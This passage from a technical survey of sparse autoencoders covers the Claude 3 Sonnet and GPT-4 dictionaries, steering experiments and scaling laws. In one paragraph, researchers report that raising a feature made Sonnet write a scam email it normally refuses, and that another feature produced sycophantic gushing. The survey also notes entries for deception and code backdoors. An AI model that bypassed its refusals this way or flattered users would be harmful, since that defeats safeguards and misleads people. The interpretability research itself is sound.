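Changing an entry's value in this way is called steering. An activation x is the dictionary's copy plus whatever the copy misses. The team changed the value of one entry in the copy, left the missed part alone and ran the rest of the model on the result. If the entry's normal activation is f, its direction is d and the chosen value is c, the new activation is

x′ = x + (c − f)d

The researchers set the entry to a chosen value at every token of the prompt and the reply. They expressed this value as a multiple of the highest value the entry reached on the autoencoder's training text. It can be negative, although the encoder itself never outputs a negative number.

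When asked about its physical form, Sonnet usually replies that it has none. With the bridge entry set to ten times its maximum, Anthropic reported, it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". Two days after the study, the company put this version of the model online for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), the model would suggest paying the bridge toll when asked how to spend $10, and would respond to a request for a love story with one about a car that longs to cross the bridge. The software developer Simon Willison, in a blog post also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, asked for names for a pet pelican, and the first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

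When the team raised the code-error entry to three times its maximum on a correct program, Sonnet invented an error message. When they set it to minus five times its maximum on a faulty program, Sonnet gave the output the program would have produced without the bug. If the prompt also left room for a new line of code, Sonnet rewrote the function correctly, though this depended on the prompt's exact wording. Entries for more abstract concepts also had the expected effects. Turning up an entry for sycophantic praise made Sonnet gush over a user who claimed to have invented "Stop and smell the roses". Turning up an entry for scam emails made it write one, which it normally refuses to do.

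The labels came from the texts on which the entries fire, and most of the steering was done on prompts where the entries were inactive, so an entry's effect could have failed to match its label. But the steering strengths were far outside the normal range. Templeton and colleagues usually needed such values to get interesting behaviour, and suspected that this was because they changed only one of several related entries that normally fire together. At around 100 times the maximum, Sonnet typically broke down, for example by repeating one token indefinitely. An effect at ten times the maximum shows that the later layers respond to the direction as the label predicts, but not how much the model relies on that direction at ordinary strengths.

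The team also compared steering with dictionary entries to a much simpler method. They took one or two texts with a concept and one or two without it, and steered with the difference between the average activations. They tried this on seven concepts for which the dictionary entries had already worked, a choice that favours the dictionary. The simple method did as well for two of them, gender bias and agreement, but had no useful effect for the other five, which included secrecy, sycophancy and code errors. Templeton and colleagues noted that with more examples the simple method might do as well as the dictionary or better.

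Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) reported a larger test on the same 34-million-entry dictionary. The researchers steered 29 entries related to social bias and politics, at strengths from −20 to 20. Sonnet's accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, held up fairly well for all 29 entries between −5 and 5 but dropped sharply outside that range. If the strengths are on the same scale as before, the bridge demonstration was well outside the −5 to 5 range.

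Some effects within the range matched the labels. Raising an entry for anti-abortion views made Sonnet choose anti-abortion answers much more often. But the same entry also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 per cent, while an entry about immigration itself raised it by only 3.9 per cent. An entry for awareness of gender bias raised the score for age bias by 13 per cent and the score for gender bias by 10 per cent. The researchers point out that they labelled the entries by the text that activates them, and there is no inherent reason why this should predict the entries' effects. In a small additional test, changing the wording of the prompt had about as many side effects as steering.

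### Entries inside a chain of reasoning

Setting an active entry to zero is a better test of whether the model uses it, because the activation stays closer to normal. The team gave Sonnet the unfinished sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", set each active entry to zero in turn, and measured how much this lowered the probability of "Sacramento", the correct answer, relative to "Albany".

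The five entries with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The prompt doesn't mention California, Los Angeles or the Lakers, so Sonnet had to supply these steps itself. When the researchers then asked about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the Bryant and Lakers entries still had large effects, but the California and Los Angeles entries had little effect, as one would expect if the model uses those two only when the question is about a state.

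Testing every entry like this is slow, so the team mostly relied on an estimate, the entry's attribution:

attribution = f × (d · g)

Here f is the entry's activation, d is its direction, and g is the gradient, which measures how fast the preference for one answer over the other changes with each number in the activation vector. Over two prompts, the estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the effects of actually removing the entries, while the strength of the activation alone had a correlation of only 0.12. The Lakers entry was the 70th most active on the prompt and the California entry the 97th, so someone who read only the most active entries would have missed both.

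Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked. With a different wrong answer for comparison, the method sometimes found entries only vaguely related to the question, such as ones for trivia or geography. On other prompts it mainly found entries for the input or the output, possibly because the intermediate steps happened in other layers.

### Comparison with neurons

Earlier neurons write part of the residual stream, so an autoencoder might only recover those neurons, which would be simpler to read directly. To check, the team compared the activations of each entry in a random sample from the smallest dictionary with those of every neuron in all the earlier layers.

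For 82 per cent of the entries, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. A neuron with a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9 per cent of the variation in an entry's activations. When the team looked at the closest neurons for a random set of entries, they found almost no resemblance in meaning. The other 18 per cent of entries each had a neuron with a correlation above 0.3, which is far more than chance would produce on a large sample of text, so neurons and entries are still partly related.

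The team also examined 50 random neurons and 50 random entries and found the neurons significantly less interpretable, because most fired in several unrelated contexts. Claude 3 Opus then ran the automated explanation test on 100 of each, and the entries did better on average. The entries also did better on the 0–3 specificity rating.

The automated comparison has the weaknesses of that kind of score, and all of these tests compare averages. A neuron that does badly when researchers look for one meaning at a time could still be useful when they read many neurons together.

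### Which concepts get an entry

Sonnet could list all 32 London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. The team found entries in the largest dictionary for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs, so around a dozen that the model knew about had no entry.

In these searches, the team gave Sonnet a short prompt that named the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five entries most active on the last token. Sonnet wrote an explanation of each entry, and a person judged whether the explanation singled out the concept. "Mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would not have counted, while "especially Richard Feynman" would barely have passed.

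The team repeated the search for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 names in each group, and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the autoencoder's training data. Common names nearly always had an entry and rare ones nearly always lacked one. The point at which a name had an even chance of an entry depended on N, the number of alive entries:

threshold frequency ≈ 1/N

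For the three dictionaries, the rule puts the threshold at about one token in a million, one in 2.7 million and one in 12 million. The measured threshold was slightly lower in each case. When the team rescaled the frequencies by the number of alive entries, the results for all three fell on roughly the same curve.

Templeton and colleagues suggest that this may reflect Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item in a collection is about 1/n as frequent as the most common. If a dictionary covers the most common concepts first, one ten times as large will reach concepts ten times as rare.

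By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion alive entries before it is likely to get its own entry. If 65 per cent of the entries were dead, as in the largest dictionary, the dictionary would need nearly 3 billion entries in total. A language model trains on trillions of tokens, so such a concept would appear thousands of times in its training data.

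A missing entry doesn't mean that the copy has lost the concept. Entries for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" could together pick out New York City. The autoencoder may also have failed to find a feature that exists, or Sonnet may never have formed one. It is unclear which, because their training texts were very similar and a name that is rare in one is rare in the other. The rule was also measured on names that a program can count, but searching for a word can't show how often sarcasm occurs.

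A larger dictionary can also divide a concept more finely. The smallest dictionary had one entry for San Francisco. The middle one had two in its place, and the largest had eleven, each for something more specific. Researchers call this splitting, and later work used it to question whether there is a correct set of entries. The two larger dictionaries also had new entries that did not come from splitting, such as a group about earthquakes with no counterpart nearby in the smallest.

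The 12 million alive entries therefore can't simply be counted as 12 million separate concepts. Eleven of them would have been a single entry in a smaller dictionary, and a larger dictionary would probably divide some of them again. Entries that lie close together are at least related. The entries for Alcatraz and the Presidio, a park beside the bridge, were near the bridge entry. Those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away, and those for tourist regions such as the Isle of Skye were further still.

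### What is missing and what it would cost

Anthropic announced that it had identified how "millions of concepts" are represented inside Sonnet. But in the paper, Templeton and colleagues wrote that they did not believe they had found anywhere near all the features, even in the one layer they studied. They had no estimate of the total, and thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short.

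Each training step takes more compute with a larger dictionary. If the autoencoder has to see each concept a fixed number of times to learn it, the amount of training text also has to grow in proportion to the number of entries, so total compute rises roughly with the square of the dictionary's size. A dictionary with a billion alive entries would need about 85 times as many entries as the 34-million one and about 85 times as much text, or some 7,000 times the compute. Templeton and colleagues expected that extracting every feature from every layer would take much more compute than training the model itself, and called this untenable without far more efficient algorithms. They suggested splitting the autoencoder into parts, only a few of which run on each token, or using information about the model's output to learn rare features from less data.

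More compute would not fix everything. There is no agreed measure of success, because nobody knows the true features to compare the entries with. The team also believed that the sparsity penalty was doing significant harm by shrinking the readings. A feature that the model builds up over many layers may be only partly present at the middle layer, and an autoencoder there can't recover the rest. Templeton and colleagues were fairly confident in the theory of features and superposition as a practical guide, but considered it poorly tested. They also thought that some concepts might take up several dimensions instead of one direction.

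The team was just as cautious about safety. The dictionaries had entries for deception, seeking power, biological weapons and backdoors in code. The team did not find this surprising in a model trained on many stories of betrayal, and wrote that they had not shown any of the entries to be useful for making a model safe. An outside critique, *EIS XIII* (2024), made the same complaint. It praised the experiments but found that they fell short of ten predictions the critic had published two weeks before the study appeared. It also raised the concern that "safety washing" might explain Anthropic's approach better than practical safety work does.

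## GPT-4: how large a dictionary must be

The work on Claude 3 Sonnet left open how many entries a dictionary for a large model needs. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied this question in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). They measured how reconstruction error falls as a dictionary grows, using GPT-2 small and a series of models of increasing size that share GPT-4's design. They then trained a dictionary of 16 million entries on GPT-4.

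For the GPT-4 series, the team recorded the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the model, on texts of 64 tokens. They subtracted the average from each activation and scaled the result to length 1. They report error as the share of variance left unexplained, so an error of 0.2 means that 80 per cent of the variance is explained.

### Fixing how many entries fire

Gao and colleagues dropped the sparsity penalty, which shrinks readings and needs tuning, and used TopK, a rule from 2013. The encoder computes a value for every entry, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero:

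f = TopK(W_e(x − b_d))

L = ‖x − x̂‖²

If four entries have the values 0.9, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3 and k is 2, TopK outputs 0.9, 0, 0.7 and 0. For the same number of active entries, TopK reconstructed activations more accurately than the ReLU design, and its lead grew with the size of the dictionary. To test for shrinkage, the team kept the same entries active and adjusted their strengths to minimise the error. This tended to raise the ReLU values but not the TopK ones. TopK's drawback is that exactly k entries are active on every token, whether the text is simple or complicated.

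The other obstacle was that, without precautions, up to 90 per cent of entries died during training, meaning that they stopped firing and so received no training signal. The team reduced this in two ways. They started each entry's encoder weights in the same direction as its decoder direction, and they added a second term to the loss. This term measures how well the strongest dead entries, typically 512 of them, can reconstruct the error that the dictionary leaves, x − x̂, so that training can adjust them. It has a weight of about 1/32 and adds about 10 per cent to the compute.

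In the 16-million-entry dictionary, 7 per cent of entries were dead by the test Anthropic had used. About 15 million were alive, compared with 12 million of the 34 million in Sonnet's dictionary. The team trained the GPT-4 dictionary on 40 billion tokens and did not have enough compute to continue until the error stopped falling.

### Error against size and sparsity

Gao and colleagues could train smaller dictionaries until the error levelled off. For GPT-4, the number of tokens this took grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of entries, so doubling the dictionary took about 57 per cent more tokens. They note that this trend cannot continue indefinitely, because each entry would eventually receive almost no training signal.

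They fitted one formula to the final errors:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k · ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

L is the error, n is the number of entries and k is the number that fire on each token. The first exponential shrinks as the dictionary grows. Within it, −0.50 sets the overall level, and 0.26 and −0.017 are the separate effects of k and n. The −0.042 makes a larger dictionary more useful when more entries fire. The second exponential is the irreducible term, or floor. It does not contain n, so adding entries never reduces it. Its level depends on −1.32, and −0.085 makes it fall slowly as k rises.

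For k = 32, the formula simplifies to

L = 1.49 · n^−0.163 + 0.20

Doubling the dictionary therefore cuts the first part by about 11 per cent and leaves the 0.20 alone. The formula gives these errors:

| Entries | Error at k = 32 | Error at k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 1 billion | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| No limit | 0.20 | 0.18 |

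The team left the 16-million-entry dictionary out of the fit because its training was incomplete, so the last three rows are extrapolations. Going from 16 million to a billion entries at k = 32 would raise explained variance from about 70 to 75 per cent.

Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor, but the formula fitted substantially worse without one. The floor describes only the range of sizes they could test, because a large enough dictionary could in principle copy every activation perfectly. Even with k = 1, a dictionary with unlimited entries could have one at every point in activation space. Such a dictionary would separate no concepts, so a low error does not prove that a dictionary is good. The formula also holds only when k is small compared with the model's width.

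When the team held k at 32, larger models in the GPT-4 series needed more dictionary entries to reach the same error, and each increase in dictionary size reduced the error less. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), the company's announcement of the work, estimates that a full map of the concepts in a leading model may take billions or trillions of entries.

The formula comes from a single layer. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted a version without the floor to 844 public dictionaries covering every layer of two open Gemma 2 models. The benefit of extra entries was high in the first layers and lower in the middle ones, then rose to a peak about five-sixths of the way through. There the exponent was within about 0.03 of GPT-4's value of 0.181 at k = 50. If GPT-4 follows the same pattern, OpenAI measured it at a depth where larger dictionaries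 help more than usual, and its middle layers would be harder to cover. Zaher and colleagues link the differences between layers to how strongly the activations curve.

### What GPT-4 loses

To test how much the information lost by the dictionary matters, the team replaced GPT-4's activations at that one layer with the dictionary's reconstruction of them. GPT-4's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Loss can be expressed as compute in this way because a language model's loss falls predictably as its training compute rises.

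The more common measure, which Anthropic used for its one-layer model, compares a language model's loss when the copy replaces the activations with its loss when the activations are removed. By this measure, the same dictionary recovers 98.2 per cent of GPT-4's performance. But even a poor copy scores well, because removing the whole residual stream ruins a language model's predictions.

### Three tests of the entries

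Since a low error can't show that entries match concepts, the team also tested the entries, mostly those from GPT-2 small.

The first test measures whether a dictionary contains concepts that a good one should have. Gao and colleagues collected 61 yes-or-no tasks, on subjects such as the sentiment of product reviews, the language of a text and people's occupations. For each task, they fitted a simple classifier to each dictionary entry on its own and kept the best result. Scores improved during training even though the autoencoder never saw the labels. For GPT-4, the best entries beat the best single numbers in the residual stream, but this is a weak baseline because the residual stream has no special axes. Gao and colleagues also describe the score as noisy and dependent on their own assumptions about which concepts are natural.

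The second test checks whether a simple description fits an entry. Unlike OpenAI's earlier automated score, it penalises descriptions that are too broad. It describes each entry with short patterns of tokens, some of which can be wildcards. It then measures precision, the share of matches on which the entry fires, and recall, the share of firings that the patterns match. One entry scored 0.97 for precision and 0.56 for recall, and another scored 0.06 and 0.05. On GPT-2, recall for TopK entries was more than 1.5 times that for ReLU entries, with slightly lower precision. The method can't describe anything subtler than a token pattern.

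The team then replaced the entries' values with the ones these patterns predicted and ran GPT-2 on the result. The model did better than it would have if the patterns had captured only pairs of adjacent tokens, which is a weak baseline.

The third test measures how narrow an entry's effects are. The team removed one entry at a time and recorded the change, c, in the score of every possible next token, at that position and later ones. They summarised the N changes as

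(Σ|c|)² / (N · Σc²)

If removing an entry shifts a tenth of the scores by the same amount and leaves the rest unchanged, the result is 0.1. The result for GPT-2's entries was between 0.10 and 0.14, compared with 0.60 for single numbers in the residual stream.

Larger dictionaries generally did better on all three tests. Raising k, the number of active entries, made the token patterns fit worse, but it made the entries better at the labelled tasks and narrowed their effects. These gains reversed at k = 512, close to GPT-2's width of 768.

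For GPT-4, the team found entries for phrases about human flaws, for algebraic rings and for concepts expressed in several languages. But they wrote that a large fraction of the entries' activations, sampled at random, did not yet fit one meaning well enough. OpenAI likewise said that many entries fired with no clear pattern. The team gave no rate for GPT-4, so the 15 million alive entries are an upper limit on the number of concepts that the dictionary separated, and probably well above the true number.

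### Rare concepts or something else

Chris Olah argues in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the missing variance may consist of concepts too rare for the dictionary to have learned. The largest Sonnet dictionary had entries for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but the model also knew about small coffee shops and could answer questions about street intersections. If each neighbourhood contains at least a hundred such places, the model has at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary found. Olah compares these missing features to dark matter and suggests that they may be the vast majority of features. Under the frequency rule measured on Sonnet, the rarer a feature is, the larger the dictionary needed to find it.

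Rare concepts explain why the error falls slowly, but not why it would have a floor. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) use a simple model in which the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and a dictionary of N entries captures the N most common features. The error from missing features is then the total frequency of the rest, which is proportional to N^−α. This is a power law that falls towards zero as N grows. If the floor in GPT-4's formula is real, some of the error must come from something other than missing features.

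Gao and colleagues suggest that activations contain components ranging from highly structured to pure noise. They trained dictionaries on random vectors of the same width as GPT-2's activations. The error fell with dictionary size n as n^−0.04, compared with about n^−0.26 for the real activations, so doubling the dictionary removed about 3 per cent of the error on noise and 16 per cent on GPT-2. A mixture of the two would produce a curve that flattens in the way they observed, so noise could cause the flattening, but the experiment does not show that it does.

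A more direct approach is to study the error itself. If a dictionary has no entry for a feature with direction φ and strength α, its error includes the piece αφ. A linear formula can largely recover this piece from the original activation by estimating α with a dot product with φ, then multiplying φ by that estimate. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) fitted such formulas for dictionaries trained on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, using 150,000 activations for fitting and 97,000 others for testing.

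The formulas predicted between 15 and 72 per cent of the variation in the error, depending on the dictionary. In the middle layers, at a fixed sparsity, the predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew, but the unpredictable part stayed about the same over several orders of magnitude of dictionary size. In some other layers the unpredictable part appeared to fall a little. Larger dictionaries also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

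Engels and colleagues argue that the predictable part of the error contains features still to be learned and that the unpredictable part mostly does not. They trained a new autoencoder on each part. The one for the unpredictable part left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for the other, and its entries were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. Both gaps fit the argument but are small. A slower, more powerful encoder cut the total error by 3 to 5 per cent but hardly changed the unpredictable part, so a weak encoder probably does not explain that part. Both parts harmed the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

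The unpredictable part could still include some very rare features, because a formula had no examples from which to learn a feature's direction if that feature never occurred in the 150,000 activations used to fit it. But rare features alone would not easily explain why this part stays constant as the dictionary grows. On this evidence, a larger dictionary would recover some of what is missing, but a substantial part would remain.

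More entries may not mean more concepts. If a concept varies along a curve, a dictionary can lower its error by covering the curve with many entries. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, a dictionary of 100 million entries captured only 3 million features for this reason. They could not determine whether real dictionaries behave this way.

### When explained variance hides the error

The size of the remainder also depends on how researchers measure it. In many language models, a few tokens, often the first in a text, have some extremely large activation values. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that these values can put up to 99.9 per cent of the total variance along one direction. A dictionary that copies this direction well gets an excellent score even if it copies everything else badly. Their dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B, a Chinese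 open model, explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33 per cent of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

If w is the share of variance along the dominant direction, and the dictionary copies that direction almost perfectly, then

error outside the direction ≈ total error / (1 − w)

When the dominant direction accounts for 99.9 per cent of the variance (w = 0.999), the reported error is a thousandth of the error on the remaining variance. Across the models tested, dictionaries with 64 active entries left 12 to 33 per cent of that remaining variance unexplained. Removing the dominant direction before training cut this error by about a third in Qwen and by less than 5 per cent in the other models.

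GPT-4's figures are probably less affected because OpenAI scaled every activation to length 1, which stops a few huge activations from dominating the average. Delisle and Tan found that this kind of scaling substantially reduced the problem in some published dictionaries. OpenAI's explained variance is not comparable with figures from studies that did not scale their activations.

### Unique and repeated training data

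A training total such as 40 billion tokens can combine the number of different activations used to train the autoencoder with the number of times each one is used. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) varied these separately in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*. They trained dictionaries of 16,000 to 128,000 entries on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, with an average of 32 entries active per token. The total number of training examples, counting repeats, was 128 million, 640 million or 1.28 billion. For each total, between 1 in 128 and all of the examples were different activations, and the rest were repeats.

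Explained variance rose quickly with the number of different activations and then levelled off. The table gives the results for 1.28 billion training examples. "Enough" means the smallest number tested that came within 0.005 of the best explained variance.

| Entries | Best explained variance | Enough different activations | Times each is used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.653 | 20 million | 64 |
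| 32,000 | 0.681 | 40 million | 32 |
| 64,000 | 0.703 | 80 million | 16 |
| 128,000 | 0.720 | 160 million | 8 |

The researchers then fitted a formula:

explained variance = 0.760 − 0.328 · D^−0.486 − 0.440 · N^−0.477

D is the number of entries in thousands. The first subtraction is the cost of a limited dictionary, and the second is the cost of limited data. N is the effective number of activations in millions, which gives repeats less and less credit:

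N = U · [1 + r(1 − e^(−R/r))]

U is the number of different activations, R is how many times each one is repeated after its first use, and r controls how quickly the benefit of repeating them shrinks. The fitted r is about 24 for the smallest dictionary and 8 for the largest, so larger dictionaries gain less from repetition. The ceiling of 0.760 leaves 24 per cent of the variance unexplained, close to the 20 per cent floor in the formula for GPT-4 with the same number of active entries.

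Researchers can store far fewer activations by reusing them during training. For the smallest dictionary, the full set of 1.28 billion takes up 9.5 terabytes, while 20 million take up about 150 gigabytes. Reuse also saves the compute needed to run the language model again, but the autoencoder still needs as much compute because it has to process every example.

The results also suggest that very large dictionaries will need more compute than OpenAI's trend implied. The number of different activations needed doubled each time the dictionary doubled, at about 1,200 per entry, while OpenAI's total training tokens grew only as n^0.65. The two trends can't both continue, because the number of different activations can't exceed the total number of training examples. If the first trend holds, total training will eventually have to grow at least in proportion to dictionary size, and compute will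 rise with about the square of the number of entries, as Templeton and colleagues had assumed.

At 1,200 different activations per entry, a dictionary of 16 million entries would need about 20 billion, half of OpenAI's total. This extrapolates from dictionaries less than a hundredth of that size, on a different model, and Koriagin and colleagues ran each configuration only once. Automated interpretability scores and scores on labelled tasks changed little once there was enough data for reconstruction, but the researchers checked this only on the three smaller dictionary sizes and did not test whether repeated runs find the same entries. At the same ratio of 1,200 per entry, a billion entries would need 1.2 trillion different activations, or about 10 petabytes at the width of Llama 3.1 8B.

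## The same tests on smaller and larger models

Anthropic and OpenAI each built their largest dictionary for one model and chose the dictionary's size themselves, so neither dictionary can show whether a larger model separates more concepts than a smaller one. Testing this requires applying one method to models of several sizes, which few studies have done.

"Separates more concepts" can also mean different things. A larger model might hold more concepts, keep them more clearly apart, or have parts that people find easier to understand. Any of these can increase without the others. For example, under the interference formula √(k/d), doubling both the model's width d and the number k of concepts active at once would leave interference unchanged. A model could also perfectly separate a concept that nobody would recognise or have a name for.

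### The number of entries

The clearest evidence that the number of interpretable entries grows with model size comes from *ScopeSAE* by Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), who trained dictionaries on four open models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters (weights). They counted 433 interpretable entries for the smallest model and 14,022 for the largest, 32 times as many for 16 times the parameters. They concluded that larger models contain more structure for a dictionary to separate.

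Most dictionaries cover one layer, but this one draws on the middle half of the model's layers and uses one activation per token. For each token, the researchers estimate how much each layer's activation contributes to predicting the next token, using the same kind of attribution score that Anthropic used for entries in Sonnet, and keep the activation with the highest score. They then train a single TopK autoencoder on the activations chosen from about 100 million tokens.

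| Model | Width | Dictionary entries | Active per token | Counted as interpretable | Share of dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 896 | 7,168 | 32 | 433 | 6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,048 | 16,384 | 64 | 5,319 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3,584 | 28,672 | 128 | 13,229 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 32,768 | 128 | 14,022 | 43% |

The researchers gave every model eight dictionary entries per dimension, so the largest model's dictionary had more than four times as many entries as the smallest's. They also raised the number of active entries and shifted the range of layers. The bigger dictionary explains only part of the increase, because the share of entries that counted also rose.

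An entry counted as interpretable if its activation exceeded 15 in at least four contexts in a sample of 10 million tokens. Nobody read the entries, so the count may include some that activate strongly but have no clear meaning.

The fixed threshold of 15 is also harder to reach in a small model. The autoencoder first rescales each activation so that its numbers have a standard deviation of 1, which makes the activation's length equal to the square root of the width, about 30 for the smallest model and 64 for the largest. An entry at strength 15 therefore has half the length of the small model's activation but less than a quarter of the large model's. Zeng and colleagues print examples of eight entries from the 1-billion-parameter model, with peak strengths from 17.8 to 24.7. If these shrank in proportion to the activation's length, five of the eight would never reach 15 in the smallest model.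 They might shrink less, because fewer entries are active in the small model and each has to cover more of the activation. A threshold set relative to the activation's length would show how much of the growth remains without this effect.

The count also grew at very different rates in the two model families. Between the two Qwen models, it rose about 30-fold for 14 times the parameters. Between the two Llama models, it rose 2.6-fold for 8 times the parameters, and the dictionary also doubled in size. Changing only the method on the 1-billion-parameter Llama had almost as large an effect. An ordinary TopK dictionary of the same size, trained on one layer, had 2,916 entries that passed, compared with 5,319 for the new method.

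To check meaning on that one model, Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 100 entries from each method for how consistently each fired on one thing. The new method's entries averaged 4.44 out of 5, compared with 4.15 for ordinary TopK. They did not report these ratings for the other three models, so the study doesn't show whether entries from larger models are easier to read.

Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 series need more dictionary entries to reach the same reconstruction error. This suggests that larger models learn more concepts, although reconstruction error doesn't measure the number of concepts.

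Training data also limits how many concepts a model can learn. *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features* (Sous and Winer, 2026) analyses a simple linear model in which rare features carry useful information. Suppose the j-th most common feature appears in one example out of j². The 100th feature then appears once in 10,000 examples, so a training set of that size contains roughly the first 100 features and few of the rest. A set of a million examples contains roughly the first 1,000. Extra parameters can't help with a feature that never occurred in training, and when parameters far outnumber examples, such features account for most of the remaining error. Developers usually increase a model's size and its training text together, so a larger model may know more concepts because it was trained on more text.

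### Neurons with one meaning each

Measuring how cleanly a network separates its concepts requires knowing what the concepts are, and nobody knows this for a real language model. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) avoided this problem in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* by making up the features themselves.

They generated 512 artificial features, about eight of them active in each sample, and squeezed them into 64 numbers with a fixed random projection. A network with one layer of neurons then had to recover all 512 strengths. For each neuron, the researchers measured

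r = (response to its strongest feature) / (sum of its responses to all features)

A neuron that responds at 1 to one feature and at 0.1 to two others has an r of 1/1.2, or 0.83. A neuron counted as monosemantic if its r was above 0.999.

Networks with more neurons had more monosemantic ones. In one network with 1,024 neurons, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron and five had two. The other four had neurons just below the threshold for counting as monosemantic. But even in very monosemantic networks, about 64 neurons responded to most features. The researchers found that these neurons adjust the network's confidence in its output.

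Extra neurons made clean separation possible, but the training procedure determined whether the network used them that way. Networks of the same size trained with a lower learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) reached the same loss but had many polysemantic neurons. Starting the neurons with negative biases reliably led to monosemantic networks on this task.

Jermyn and colleagues also kept the number of features at 512 while adding neurons. A larger real model may use its extra neurons for new concepts, in which case each neuron could stay as mixed as before.

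### Overlap between token directions

In real language models, researchers can measure separation for tokens, one set of items whose identity is known. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used tokens to connect superposition with the familiar pattern of a language model's loss falling along a smooth curve as the model grows.

They began with a version of Elhage and colleagues' toy network, which compresses n features into m numbers. In their main experiments, n was 10,240 and some features occurred more often than others. They controlled how much superposition the network used by changing a training setting that shrinks or grows the weights.

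With weak superposition, a network of width m represents roughly the m most common features and ignores the rest. Its error therefore follows the same kind of power law as the error of a dictionary that lacks rare features. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the error falls as 1/m^(α−1), so the benefit of extra width depends on the data. With α at 1.2, doubling the width cuts the error by only about 13 per cent.

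With strong superposition, the network represents every feature and its error comes from interference, so it depends on the squared overlap between directions. When ν directions of length 1 share m dimensions, the largest overlap between any two is at least

κ = √((ν − m) / (m(ν − 1)))

For 50,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, κ² is 0.00098. In 2,000 dimensions it is 0.00048, about half. When the number of directions ν is much larger than the number of dimensions m, κ² is close to 1/m, so the error of a network that spreads its directions out well falls as 1/m. The error fell this way in the toy networks for a wide range of feature frequencies, as long as the frequencies did not drop off too steeply (α up to about 1.5).

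Liu and colleagues then turned to four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. A language model's last step multiplies the final activation by a matrix that holds one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/m. To relate this to performance, they fitted the models' losses with

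L = C/m^a + L₀

where L₀ is the part that does not depend on size, such as the unpredictability of the text itself. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04. For the Chinchilla models, a series that DeepMind trained to study scaling, they inferred 0.88 ± 0.06. With a at 0.91, doubling the width removes about 47 per cent of the part of the loss that depends on size.

The token measurements are good evidence that wider models have less interference between any two tokens. But random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, which falls as models get wider, so the decline doesn't show that larger models learned to separate their tokens better.

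The link from overlap to loss is less certain, because wider models in these families are usually deeper as well. Liu and colleagues assume that the loss from processing text in the layers falls at a similar rate to the loss from overlap, but they did not measure the two separately. They also acknowledge that they did not solve the toy model rigorously.

A model's vocabulary is a known list, typically of tens of thousands of tokens, while the number of abstract concepts is unknown. In a model of width m, the arrangement that minimises overlap can hold at most m(m+1)/2 directions, or about 8.4 million for a width of 4,096. A vocabulary fits easily within that limit, but hundreds of millions of concepts would exceed it. In the toy networks, the rarer features beyond a similar limit had larger overlaps. The study also covered only the output matrix, not the middle layers where Anthropic searched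 for abstract concepts, so it provides no direct evidence about the overlap between the directions for sarcasm and flattery, for instance.

The study also gives reason to doubt that better models separate concepts more cleanly. Among toy networks of the same width, those with more superposition, meaning they packed in more features that overlapped, had lower losses. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers might train more efficient models by encouraging superposition.

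### Steering 512 labelled concepts

In February 2026 the journal *Science* published a study that compared models by how easily researchers could steer them. Daniel Beaglehole, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, Mikhail Belkin and Enric Boix-Adserà chose 512 concepts in advance. According to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*, these fell into five classes: fears (of marriage or buttons), types of expert, moods, fondness for a place, and personas such as Ada Lovelace. The team tested large open models, including Llama and DeepSeek, but could not test closed ones such as Claude. They found that "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable", as quoted in UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026).

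The method is supervised. To find a direction for fear of marriage, the researchers ask the model for its thoughts on general statements such as "Life is what you make of it". Half of the prompts begin with an instruction to act as someone who is afraid of marriage. The researchers then train a classifier to distinguish the two halves using the model's activations.

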